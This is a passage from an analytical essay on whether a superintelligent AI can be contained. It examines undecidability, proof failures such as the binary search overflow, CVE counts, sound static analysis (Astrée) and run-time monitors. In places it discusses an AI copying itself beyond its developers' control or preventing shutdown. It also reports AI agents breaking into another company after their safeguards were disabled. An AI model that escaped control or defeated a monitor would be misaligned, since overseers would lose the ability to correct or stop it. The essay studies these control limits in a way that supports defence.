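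The two arguments are compatible. In the online discussion *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a participant maintains that the halting problem is no obstacle to proving strong security properties for almost every program that people want to run. The same participant calls progress towards such proofs "frustratingly slow" and thinks that mundane programming mistakes in an AI with supposedly good goals could easily kill everyone. On this view, the danger would be almost as great if every question about programs were decidable, because engineers could still ask the wrong question.

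### What a missing proof can mean

When people say that software has no guarantee, they may mean any of three things:

- **No general method exists.** Theorem 1 establishes this for harm. It is a claim about all programs together.
- **No proof exists for this program.** One possible reason is that the program is unsafe, since a sound proof can't establish something false. Another is that the program is safe but the accepted axioms are too weak to prove it, as with the machine that searches for a contradiction in the ZF axioms.
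- **Nobody has produced a proof for this program.** The work may be too expensive, or no one may have tried.

A proof may exist even if there is no general method for finding one and nobody has found one yet, as the eventual proof about the five-state machine Skelet #17 showed.

Alfonseca and colleagues conflate these claims when they discuss phones. They say that programs run without a formal guarantee, which means only that nobody has produced one. But when they say there is "no way of proving" that an app won't start a nuclear war, they seem to mean that no proof exists. They also mention the lack of a general method, but that explains neither why nobody has produced a proof nor why none would exist.

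The missing proof has more ordinary explanations. A phone contains an enormous amount of code from many companies, the code changes every few weeks, and no one has written down exactly what it would mean for all of it to be safe. Whether an app could launch a missile also depends much more on how the military has connected its launch systems than on the app, so an engineer who wanted to rule out a launch would do better to start with those systems.

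A missing proof is also poor evidence that a program misbehaves. Many unproved programs work well, and at least one famous program failed despite a textbook proof that it was correct.

### A proof that missed a bug

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating this on what remains. A list of a billion items takes about 30 rounds. In his textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986), Jon Bentley presented a binary search program, proved it correct and tested it.

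Twenty years later, Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that Bentley's program contained a bug. Bloch had made the same mistake in the version he wrote for Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

The mistake is in the line that finds the middle, which computes (low + high) / 2, where low and high are the positions of the first and last items the program still has to consider. Java stores each position as a 32-bit integer, which can be at most 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If low + high exceeds this, the sum wraps around to a negative number.

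If a list has 1.5 billion items, numbered from 0, and the target is in the upper half, then after one round low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999. Their sum is 2,249,999,999, which is too large, so Java stores −2,044,967,297. Half of that is roughly minus one billion. The list has no item at that position, so the program stops with an error. The same mistake in the language C has unpredictable results, because the program may use an unrelated part of memory.

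Bentley had written that the line sets the middle to the average of the two positions, rounded down. That is true of mathematical integers, which have no maximum, but not of 32-bit integers, so his proof was in effect about a slightly different program from the one people ran. *A Survey of Binary Search* mentions a long debate about whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type, but the program fails on the same lists either way.

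This failure has nothing to do with undecidability. It is easy to prove that a binary search finishes, because each round leaves fewer items to consider. The condition for failure is also easy to state exactly, and replacing the faulty expression with low + (high − low) / 2 avoids it, because the result never exceeds high. Bentley's proof was wrong because real computers are finite, which also makes halting decidable for them in principle. Reasoning about an idealised machine can therefore make checking look impossible when it is only very slow, or make a program look correct when it isn't.

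Bloch also got one of his own corrections wrong. In February 2008 he credited Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, with pointing out that his proposed fix for C was not guaranteed to work under the rules of that language. Bloch concluded that programs have to be tested as well as proved correct. Testing would have been little help in 1986, however, because the bug appears only in lists of roughly a billion items or more, and Bloch calls lists of that size inconceivable at the time.

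Yampolskiy quotes Kruel's argument that an AI is not a random draw from all possible minds, because each new generation has to be better than its rivals at understanding and doing what people mean, or it will not survive research and the market. Yampolskiy replies that being better does not mean being good, and that almost all existing software is evidence of a poor development process. The binary search bug suggests a more specific weakness in Kruel's argument. Research and markets remove the failures that people run into, but do little about a failure that needs conditions nobody has yet met, such as a list longer than any that existed when the program was written.

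### What the counts of known flaws show

Nobody counts all software defects, but public databases count vulnerabilities, the defects an attacker could exploit. Each receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, reported that CVE submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025.

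The number of recorded vulnerabilities then grew even faster. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported that FIRST, an international association of security teams, had forecast about 66,000 for the year. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported on 30 September that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had already counted more than 67,000, with a projection of 96,000 by December. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) gave figures for individual companies.

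| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disclosures in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | Greig |
| Fixes in Oracle's July update | 309 (2025) | 1,449 (2026) | Business Standard |
| Fixes in comparable Chrome updates | 11 (2025) | 433 (2026) | Business Standard |
| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploited | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January to August 2026) | Greig |

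FIRST attributes most of the unexpected rise in 2026 to AI tools that look for flaws on their own. Mozilla engineers combined Anthropic's AI models with their existing system for feeding programs random input, and found and fixed 271 bugs for a single Firefox release. Google's head of engineering for Chrome also credits better AI models and Google's investment in using them. AI is not the only cause, since 2025 was already a record year. Help Net Security lists others, including the growth of software in general, the first serious scrutiny of some open-source projects, and organisations adding old flaws to their catalogues.

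These figures count discoveries, so they are weak evidence about whether software became worse in 2026. Many of the Firefox bugs had been in the browser for years, so earlier counts understated how often engineers were wrong about their own code. This supports the bug-record argument. The mistakes behind such flaws are often mundane. For example, a program may write past the end of a block of memory or treat text from a stranger as a command.

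No algorithm can find every mistake of this kind in every program, yet people and AI tools found 271 bugs in Firefox. Finding a bug proves that the code is faulty, much as watching a program stop proves that it halts, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the code has no bugs. The 271 fixes don't show that Firefox has no more bugs.

The counts also partly support the word-processor argument, because few of these flaws lead to any known attack. Business Standard reported in late July that the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities showed no rise in 2026. Google's later count does show a rise, with 141 in eight months, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher than in 2025. But 141 is a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of flaws disclosed over the same period. People who used browsers with hundreds of undiscovered bugs mostly came to no harm.

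### Failures that people can repair

People can tolerate bad software largely because they can fix it. Someone notices a failure, the damage is limited, the developer issues a patch, and users are still there to install it. Sometimes the developer finds the flaw first, as Google's own staff and tools did with 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws.

Developers have less time to repair flaws before attackers exploit them. An autonomous research agent discovered a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust, and Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups had joined in by the end of the week. A patch can even help attackers, who use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the developer fixed. Human work also limits how fast flaws can be repaired. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in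 2025, far more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind, and in April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every one.

Some software failures do irreversible harm but leave people able to investigate them and prevent another. Faulty flight-control software contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the software.

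People might be unable to patch a superintelligence if it copied itself to computers that its developers didn't control, or stopped people from switching it off. To those who say that people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, Yampolskiy replies that computer viruses are already a crude kind of malevolent AI, and that turning them off is not a practical solution. The possible inability to patch a superintelligence is the most serious problem for using the word-processor argument to justify running one. It is reasonable to run a word processor without a guarantee because people can repair its failures, but they may not be able to repair a superintelligence's.

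The story that Alfonseca and colleagues end with illustrates this point, though they do not develop it. They quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's account of "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener's moral is that magic, like a computer, carries out instructions literally. But the father also has two wishes left after his son dies, and neither undoes the harm.

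The error rate also has to be smaller when failures are final than when they can be repaired. Suppose each run of a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, independently of the others. A thousand runs will produce one failure on average, and if people can repair it, the repair should make the next one less likely. If any failure is final, the chance of completing all thousand runs without one is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. To keep the total risk over a million runs below one per cent, the risk per run would have to be below about one in a hundred million.

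Alfonseca and colleagues' "arbitrarily small" error rate could in theory meet that standard, but this would be hard to confirm. Testers would need hundreds of millions of realistic trials to measure such a low rate directly, and each trial would carry the risk they were trying to measure. The standard applies only to allowing harmful runs, since people can always review a harmless run that the checker blocked.

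Yampolskiy thinks developers should bear the burden of proving that an AI is safe, regardless of its capabilities, what it learns and how long people use it. He compares this to proving that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, and says that the best anyone can hope for is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". Nearly any machine has some chance of behaving safely, so what matters is how high that chance is. In a later article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that some kinds of control may be possible in certain situations but concludes that partial control is probably not enough in most cases.

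Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* goes further, arguing that people can have only probabilistic confidence in mathematicians' proofs and engineers' software, and that this is unacceptable for controlling AI when the stakes are so high. By that standard, no evidence could be good enough, because even a machine-checked proof of safety might rest on a false assumption, as Bentley's proof did. The argument doesn't depend on the halting problem, since it would rule out a superintelligence even if harm were decidable. A more usable standard would require more confidence as the possible loss grows, and would treat a loss that ends all chance of correction as the largest.

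A good safety record alone does not meet that standard. Yampolskiy repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of remarks that AI researchers may come to regret. One is that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will. Another is that nobody asks for proof that horses are safe, although they are stronger than people. Inferring from the safe use of phones that a superintelligence would be safe would be a similar mistake, which Alfonseca and colleagues do not make.

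No one has shown that a superintelligence's first failure would be final. That depends on how capable the machine is, what it can reach and whether people can still stop it, and none of these follows from a theorem about programs in general. Less capable systems have already failed in ways that people could correct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. According to Business Standard, OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards because it meant the agents to stay inside an isolated environment for security tests. OpenAI could still investigate and tighten its controls afterwards. Developers can learn from such a failure before they build something more capable, but the absence of a catastrophe in this case is only weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do after the same mistake.

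## Program analysis that may answer "unknown"

Software engineers use tools that check programs for undecidable properties. Like the deciders in the busy beaver project, these tools always finish because they can answer "unknown" when they can't settle a case. Alfonseca and colleagues' function Harm can return only TRUE or FALSE, so Theorem 1 doesn't rule out a checker that can also return "unknown".

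### Three verdicts

*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) defines a three-way tester as a program that always finishes, answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and is never wrong when it answers "yes" or "no". A similar tester for harm would answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". Such testers exist, because one that always answers "unknown" meets the definition. How useful a tester is in practice depends on how often it can answer "safe" or "unsafe" for programs that people want to run.

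No tester can answer every time. Valmari points out that if someone works out the answer to a case a tester couldn't settle, they can add it to the tester as a special case, but that Turing's proof applies to the improved tester too.

Proving a program safe is usually harder than proving it unsafe. Calude and Stay (2008) write in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that the main difficulty of the halting problem is detecting the programs that never stop. HaltHarm does harm when T halts, so one finished simulation of T proves HaltHarm unsafe, but proving it safe requires reasoning about infinitely many steps.

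A computer can search for such arguments. *The domino problem is decidable for robust tilesets* (2024) calls a Turing machine robust if, on every input, it either halts or has a proof that it doesn't. Running a robust machine while searching through possible proofs will therefore eventually show whether it halts. But no algorithm can decide which machines are robust, so there is no general way to tell in advance whether the search will end. A practical tool stops after a set time and answers "unknown" if it has found neither a halt nor a proof.

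The people using the tool then have to decide whether to run the programs it labels "unknown". If they refuse them all, they never run a harmful program, but they also reject some safe ones, which are false alarms. Allowing them all avoids these false alarms but risks running something harmful.

### Tracking variables as intervals

Abstract interpretation can prove a program safe for all inputs without trying them one by one. It analyzes the code using sets of possible values instead of actual values. These sets include every value that can occur and may include some that can't, so if nothing in them is harmful, the program is safe. The simplest tools use intervals, which record only the lowest and highest value each variable could have.

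Suppose a program controls a drug pump that must never deliver more than 10 milligrams. Both versions below deliver exactly 10.

| Line | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 0 | a = 0 |
| 2 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
| 3 | while a < 5, repeat line 4 | while a < 5, repeat line 4 |
| 4 | a = a + 1 | a = a + 1 and b = b − 1 |
| 5 | deliver a + b | deliver a + b |

In version 1, a is 0 when the program first reaches line 3. After one pass through the loop it could be 0 or 1, so the interval becomes [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on. Following a long loop this way might never finish, so the tool assumes that a could be any number from 0 upwards. It then applies the loop's condition, which lets only values below 5 reach line 4. Line 4 raises them to at most 5, so a must lie in [0, 5] at line 3. The loop ends only when a is at least 5, so a is exactly 5 at line 5. Since b is still 5, the dose is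 10 and the tool answers "safe". The interval [0, 5] is a closed set like those in the busy beaver proof.

In version 2, a is again 5 at the end, but the tool can't determine b. It keeps a separate interval for each variable, with no record that b is 5 only when a is 5. The intervals don't rule out the loop lowering b indefinitely, so b could be anything up to 10. The tool calculates that a + b could be as high as 15 and warns of an overdose. This is a false alarm, since a + b is 10 throughout.

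A tool that tracked relationships between variables could also prove version 2 safe. *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs* (2024) lists several ways to do this. One of them, the octagon domain, also records limits on the sum and difference of each pair of variables. Here a + b starts at 10 and line 4 doesn't change it, so the octagon domain can prove the program safe. Richer descriptions usually need more computation, and each still fails on some safe programs. The programmer could also rewrite version 2 as version 1.

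### Proving that a program stops

Binary search must finish because each round leaves fewer items to consider. Termination provers look for this kind of argument automatically by searching for a ranking function, which assigns a non-negative whole number to each state of a loop and falls on every pass. Such a number can't keep falling forever, so the loop must end. For the pump programs, 5 − a is a ranking function.

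A prover needs more than a single number to show that some loops stop. Suppose a program stores two whole numbers, x and y, and continues while both are above zero. On each pass it either lowers y by 1, or lowers x by 1 and replaces y with any whole number the user types in. The sum x + y can rise, because the user might type a billion. But a prover can order the pairs (x, y) the way a dictionary orders words, comparing x first and looking at y only if the x values are equal. Every pass moves to an earlier pair, and no sequence of such moves goes on forever. The program therefore always stops, though nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

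A termination prover answers "unknown" when it finds no ranking function, even if one exists. For example, one program halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. If the program always stops, the number of passes remaining is a ranking function. But nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture, which is that this program always stops.

Microsoft's T2 prover has automatically proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers, which operate hardware such as printers, always finish. Microsoft researchers have suggested that future termination provers might work on 99.9 per cent of programs written by humans. This figure is a forecast, not a measured success rate, and it doesn't cover programs that a computer finds by search or training. Proving that a program halts also doesn't prove that it is safe. For example, a proof that T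 halts would show that HaltHarm is harmful.

### Checking a limited number of steps

Another approach, which engineers call bounded checking, is to ask whether a program will do harm within its first N steps. This is decidable even for a universal machine, because a checker can simulate those steps and see whether harm occurs. If the input can vary, there are still only finitely many cases to try, because the program can read only a limited amount of input in N steps. HaltHarm poses no special difficulty, since the checker only has to determine whether T stops soon enough for the harm to happen by step N.

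If the checker finds harm, engineers get an example they can replay and study. If it finds none, the program is safe for N steps and its later behaviour is unknown. However large N is, a program can wait until step N + 1 to cause harm. Some programs, such as the busy beaver machine Skelet #1, also take an enormously long time to settle into a repeating pattern without being designed to.

Operators could switch the machine off after N steps, so that what it would have done later no longer mattered. This would work if they could be sure of switching it off and if nothing it had already produced did harm afterwards. The second condition is hard to meet for a machine that people consult about epidemics, because its advice could do harm long after the computation ended.

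A checker can also reason backwards, as the blog post *halting problem solution* (2022) describes. It starts from the outcome in question and works out which earlier situations could have led to it. If it finds that no path leads to the outcome, the program will never reach it. If it can still trace a path back after a set number of steps, the program might reach it. Backward reasoning can prove that a program is safe forever, which bounded checking usually can't do.

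### Astrée and flight-control software

The best-documented industrial example is Astrée, a tool that uses abstract interpretation to check C programs for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading outside an array, or calculating a number too large to store. The first Ariane 5 rocket had to be destroyed in flight because of an error of the last kind (IEEE CSS, 2019). Astrée's designers knew that no tool could find all the real errors in every program without false alarms, so they chose to have it report every possible error and accept some false alarms, according to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*.

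According to LIP6's *AstréeA*, Astrée's results on Airbus flight-control software disproved some engineers' view that sound tools would produce too many false alarms to be useful. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* reports that Astrée analysed one program of 70,000 lines in an hour and another of 380,000 lines in ten and a half hours, with no false alarms on either. IEEE CSS reports that a 14-hour analysis of the A380's flight-control code also produced no false alarms. Cousot (2007) puts the A380's primary flight-control software at a million lines.

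*Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) recounts how the developers kept adding new kinds of abstract description, and refining old ones, until no false alarms remained on a target family of Airbus programs. One of these descriptions deals with digital filters, which are common in control software. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write that, for safety and industrial reasons, even a small number of initial false alarms must be reduced to zero. In another paper, they describe two stages of specialisation. The toolmakers first design the analysis for one class of properties and one family of programs, and users then tune it for each program.

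The zero therefore applies to Astrée when it is used on the programs its developers adapted it to. Astrée doesn't handle recursion or programs that request memory as they run, and *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* concedes that for most of the C programs Astrée does accept, the analysis can't be both precise and efficient. A successor, AstréeA, had the harder task of analysing 1.6 million lines of Airbus software in which several processes run at once. After four years it could analyse all of it, "albeit with many alarms", according to *INS*, a project page from the French research funder ANR. Even a result with no alarms from Astrée doesn't show that an aircraft responds correctly to its pilot, which would take a much fuller proof of correctness.

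### Which errors have to remain

The three verdicts let us separate the two kinds of error that Alfonseca and colleagues combine in their "arbitrarily small" but positive error rate.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 programs to a sound tool, and 10 of them are harmful. The tool proves 900 safe and 6 unsafe. It returns "unknown" for the other 94, of which 90 are safe and 4 are harmful. If the developers refuse all 94, they make 90 mistakes, an overall error rate of 9 per cent, but run nothing harmful. If they allow all 94, they make only 4 mistakes, and the overall error rate falls to 0.4 per cent, less than a twentieth of the rate under the first policy, but they run 4 harmful programs.

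A sound tool that refuses every program for which its answer is "unknown" never approves a harmful one. Because of undecidability, any checker that has to approve or refuse every possible program must make some errors, but these can all be refusals of safe programs. Alfonseca and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for errors in general but not for approvals of harmful programs, which are the errors that matter most.

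This zero is relative to the tool's specification and its model of the machine. A tool can approve a harmful program if the specification leaves out some kind of harm, or if the model is wrong in the way Bentley's proof was wrong about integers. The tool may also have a bug. These are serious risks, and nobody can promise to reduce them to zero. But they don't come from undecidability, and Theorem 1 doesn't indicate how large they are.

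Refusing all 94 programs still fails under Alfonseca and colleagues' if-and-only-if definition, because the 90 refusals of safe programs count as failures of containment. In ordinary usage the machine would be contained, and the refusals of safe programs would be a drawback. The looser definition in their glossary doesn't help either, because an "unknown" verdict is presumably not "a reason to predict" harm, so the strategy would have to let programs with that verdict through.

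### Approximate solutions to the halting problem

For their error rate, Alfonseca and colleagues cite two papers on approximating the halting problem. The first, by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler (2005), in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, asks how often an algorithm must be wrong about programs and inputs of a given size. It considers languages in which copies of each program's behaviour make up at least some fixed share of all programs at every large size. For these languages it proves two results:

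- There is a fixed error rate above zero that every algorithm reaches or exceeds at infinitely many sizes.
- For any target above zero, however small, some algorithm has an error rate no higher than the target at infinitely many sizes.

"Arbitrarily small" describes only the second result. The first means that no algorithm can keep its error rate below the fixed level at every large size.

The method behind the second result is also of little practical use. The algorithm takes an estimate of the share of programs of a given size that halt, runs all of them until roughly that share has stopped, and classifies the rest as never halting. Among the estimates 0 per cent, 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on, at least one must be close to the true share at infinitely many sizes, but the proof doesn't show which estimate is right or at which sizes.

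Köhler and colleagues also show how to limit the algorithm to one kind of error, classifying halting programs as non-halting, without increasing the error rate. For HaltHarm, the equivalent error would be classifying harmful runs as safe, whereas containment needs any errors to be safe runs classified as harmful.

The second paper, Calude and Dumitrescu's *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem* (2018), has the same problem. Its algorithm runs a program until a calculated cut-off time, then reports that the program halts if it has stopped and that it never halts if it is still running. The second answer is wrong for any program that halts after the cut-off. The cut-off is chosen so that these make up at most a fraction 1/M of halting programs, where M can be as large as desired and the fraction depends on an assumed probability distribution of running times.

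The bound limits the share of halting programs that the algorithm misses, but not the share of "never halts" verdicts that are wrong. Suppose M is 100 and, counting each program equally for simplicity, a collection has 1,000 programs that halt and 10 that don't. Up to 10 of the halting programs could outlast the cut-off, so as many as 10 of 20 "never halts" verdicts could be wrong.

The choice of distribution matters even more. In their main example, Calude and Dumitrescu number all programs and weight the halting ones in proportion to 2^−x / t, where x is the program's number and t is its running time. The factor 2^−x halves with each program in the list, so a program as long as a superintelligence's would have almost no weight. The average error could be tiny even if the algorithm were wrong about every program of that length. The cut-off is also the same for every program, so anyone who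 knew it could write a program that waited until just after it to do harm. Calude and Dumitrescu acknowledge that the cut-off could be very large, and suggest testing the distribution against a sample of actual running times.

### Why random programs are a poor guide

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) gives an algorithm that correctly decides halting for almost all Turing machines, meaning that the share it settles approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. The machines in the paper have a tape with a left end, and a machine that stops working because it moves past that end is counted as not halting.

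The machine starts at the left end, and half of all possible rules for its first step send it left, so half of all machines fall off immediately. The others move roughly at random, because a machine with a huge number of states usually enters a new state at each early step, and the rule for a new state is as likely to send it left as right. Such a random walk eventually falls off the left end with probability 1, and in nearly all large machines this happens before any state repeats. The algorithm therefore only has to run an n-state machine for n steps and check whether it falls off.

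Hamkins and Miasnikov call this behaviour "both typical and trivial". Their argument doesn't work for tapes that are endless in both directions, another common model, because there is no end to fall off. For such machines they can settle only the roughly 13.5 per cent that have no instruction to halt. A machine with n states has 2n rules, and each can lead to any of n + 1 states, including the halting state. The share of machines with no rule leading to the halting state is (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which approaches 1/e², or about 0.135, as n grows.

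Their theorem shows that a containment checker can have a very low error rate and still approve every harmful program. On the one-way tape, almost no large random machine halts, so HaltHarm is harmless for almost every large T. A checker that always answered "safe" would therefore have an error rate arbitrarily close to zero.

Valmari calls such cases "an anomaly stealing the result", and they also occur in programming languages. Köhler and colleagues studied BF, a language with eight symbols, two of which are brackets that must match. The share of strings with matching brackets shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, so an algorithm can be right about almost every string by checking only the brackets. Köhler and colleagues avoid this in their main results by counting only valid programs.

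The pessimistic results have a similar weakness. Valmari proves that in some languages the share of cases a tester can't settle never shrinks to zero. In one of his proofs, these cases all behave like a single program that runs the tester on its input and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. If the language allows code that never runs, many of these cases could be copies of that program padded with such code. These copies may make up a fixed share of all possible programs, but nobody would write them for a practical purpose.

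Neither kind of result shows how often a tool would succeed on programs that people design. Flight-control software is extremely rare among all possible programs, and Astrée works on it because engineers wrote it in a regular style for a known purpose. A trained AI would be just as unusual, since its developers would have selected it for what it can do. They might also have unintentionally selected for behaviour that is hard to analyse. The only good way to find out how often a tool answers "unknown" about such systems is to try it on them.

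### If the answer is "unknown" for every capable AI

A tool might turn out to answer "unknown" for every AI capable enough to be worth building. Developers who built only what it approved would avoid building a harmful superintelligence, but only because they would build no superintelligence at all, and they wouldn't need program analysis for that. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same objection to sealing a machine in a Faraday cage. They also doubt that a program restricted enough for existing verification techniques could do a superintelligence's work.

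Astrée's history gives this reply some support. Its developers checked regular code for a simple property and worked closely with Airbus. Their successor tool still produced many alarms on a harder Airbus program. A superintelligence would presumably be much less regular, and harm to humans is much harder to specify than division by zero.

This argument rests on engineering experience, however, and Theorem 1 doesn't establish it. The theorem implies that every tool leaves some programs unsettled, but not that capable AIs must be among them. Developers can respond to an "unknown" by improving the tool, as Astrée's developers did, or by changing the program, as the pump's programmer could. How far they could change a capable AI without making it useless is an open question. They could also run the program anyway under a run-time monitor, which would have to recognise a forbidden action only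 when the program was about to take it.

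## Preventing a harmful act without predicting it

Operators who run an unproved program under a run-time monitor don't have to decide in advance whether it is harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues' function Control must decide in advance, because it either disables a run or allows all of it before the run begins. But boxing and tripwires, two of the control methods they list from Bostrom, don't require this prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues also mention a proposal for oversight programs that would monitor AI systems in operation, but they don't discuss whether their theorem applies to such programs.

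### The red button

In July 2016, within two weeks of the preprint, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong proposed a thought experiment in *open thread jul 11 jul 17 2016* (2016). In the imagined world, the only way to harm people is to press a big red button. No general procedure can tell, for every computer able to press the button, whether it will. But without predicting what a machine would do, engineers could still build a useful one with no access to the button, or add hardware that blows the machine up if it gets too close.

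The commenter accepts that engineers probably couldn't isolate a real machine so completely. The preprint's introduction gives some reasons for this, but the proof doesn't use them.

The proof of Theorem 1 itself relies on isolation. The reduction works only because running T can't hurt anyone, which Alfonseca and colleagues know without analysing T. This holds for every possible T, including those whose behaviour nobody can predict, because an isolated Turing machine has no means of acting on the outside world.

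HaltHarm does harm through one operation, the call to HarmHumans(). A monitor could intercept that call and let everything else through. If T never halts, the program never reaches the call, and if T halts, the monitor blocks it. Either way, nobody gets hurt, and the monitor doesn't have to determine whether T halts. Predicting whether the call will ever come could mean considering an unlimited number of future steps, but the monitor only has to check whether the next operation is the call, which it can do by reading the operation's name. The same monitor would work if T were Antihydra, the six-state machine that mathematicians can't prove will run forever.

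A sound analysis would have to answer "unknown" for some harmless runs of HaltHarm, but the monitor lets every harmless run continue untouched. The monitor therefore achieves everything Control was meant to achieve, so people don't need Control's answer, at least for HaltHarm. This doesn't refute Corollary 3, because the monitor never computes that answer.

The example is easy because Assumption 2 makes harm an explicit operation in the programming language. Real harm rarely comes with a label.

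### What a monitor can enforce

The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it has access only to the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, and can respond only by stopping the program. He found that such a rule must meet three requirements:

- It applies to each run separately, whatever the program might have done in other runs.
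- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put this right. The monitor can't wait to see whether the program corrects itself, because the program might stop first.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property. It requires that some specified bad thing never happens, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of safety.

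Schneider's first example is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, which allows everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. However long the program runs, the monitor only has to store whether it has read a file.

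A monitor can't enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen. Suppose a shop's software must eventually deliver whatever a customer has paid for. However long the customer has waited, the software might still deliver, so no finite run breaks the rule. Stopping the software would only ensure that the customer got nothing. Similarly, a monitor could stop a machine from releasing a virus but couldn't make it find a vaccine.

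Rules about what a program reveals also fall outside the class. If a secret number is 42, a program that prints the secret and a program that always prints 42 give the same output, but only the first reveals the number. Their runs can look identical, so to tell them apart the monitor would have to know what each program would have printed if the secret had been different.

Some safety properties are unenforceable because a monitor can't physically prevent the events that would violate them. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block the login, but it can't enforce a rule that the system must answer every request within three minutes,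 because it can't stop time.

The monitor's response must also be harmless. Stopping a program that controls a hospital ventilator could kill the patient, so its monitor would need a safer response, such as switching to a simple backup controller.

### Static checks and rewriting

Schneider's account left open what other mechanisms could do. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared monitors with two alternatives. One, a static check, accepts or rejects a program before it runs and must always decide in finite time. The rules it can enforce without rejecting any program that obeys them are the decidable ones. Control is a static check in this sense, so Corollary 3 is a result about static checks.

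A monitor can enforce every rule that a static check can, because it can run the same check when the program loads. It can also enforce some undecidable rules by stopping a program just before it breaks them. For example, a rule might forbid programs from writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. No algorithm can decide which programs will obey this rule, but a monitor can enforce it by checking each write before it happens and blocking any to the boot sector.

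The other option is to rewrite the program before running it. The new version must obey the rule, and it must behave equivalently to the original if the original already obeyed the rule. For example, a rewriter could replace HarmHumans() with an instruction that does nothing. Harmless runs never reach that instruction, so they would behave as before.

Rewriting can even enforce some rules that a monitor can't. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and a program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A monitor could run a second copy of the program without the file and compare the two runs. But two runs can be equivalent without matching step by step, so the monitor might have to wait indefinitely to determine whether a difference mattered. A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file. The program then can't react to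 the file, and it behaves as before if it would have ignored the file anyway, so nobody has to predict whether it would have reacted.

| Rule | Static check | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| It behaves as if the secret file didn't exist | No | No | Yes |
| It halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

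The last row shows that rewriting also has limits. Hamlen and colleagues prove that a rewriter could be used to solve an undecidable problem if it enforced this rule without changing which inputs make an obedient program halt.

### Three conditions for a real monitor

A monitor can protect people from a real machine only if every route to the harm passes through the monitor, the monitor can recognise the harmful act before it takes effect, and the machine cannot alter the monitor.

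The first two conditions depend heavily on how engineers write the rule. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, some of which may be buried deep in the system. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools), finds monitors the most practical approach but says they offer guarantees about only one step or a short series of steps. A rule about single actions can miss harm that results from several permitted actions together.

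*Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for such agents. Its test policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. People easily make mistakes in policies of this size, so the system also looks for a proof that no sequence of permitted actions can lead to a specified bad state. A language model writes the proof, and a separate program, Lean, checks it. The proof is about the policy, so it can succeed even if nobody can predict what the agent will try to do.

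A monitor is well suited to stopping a program from deleting a file. On an ordinary computer, a program has to ask the operating system to delete a file, and the operating system can refuse. The request names the file, so the monitor can recognise it before the file is deleted. The hardware can keep the program out of the memory where the monitor runs. The engineers still have to cover other ways of destroying the contents, such as overwriting them with zeros. This may take a lot of work, but they don't have to predict whether the program will ever try to destroy the file.

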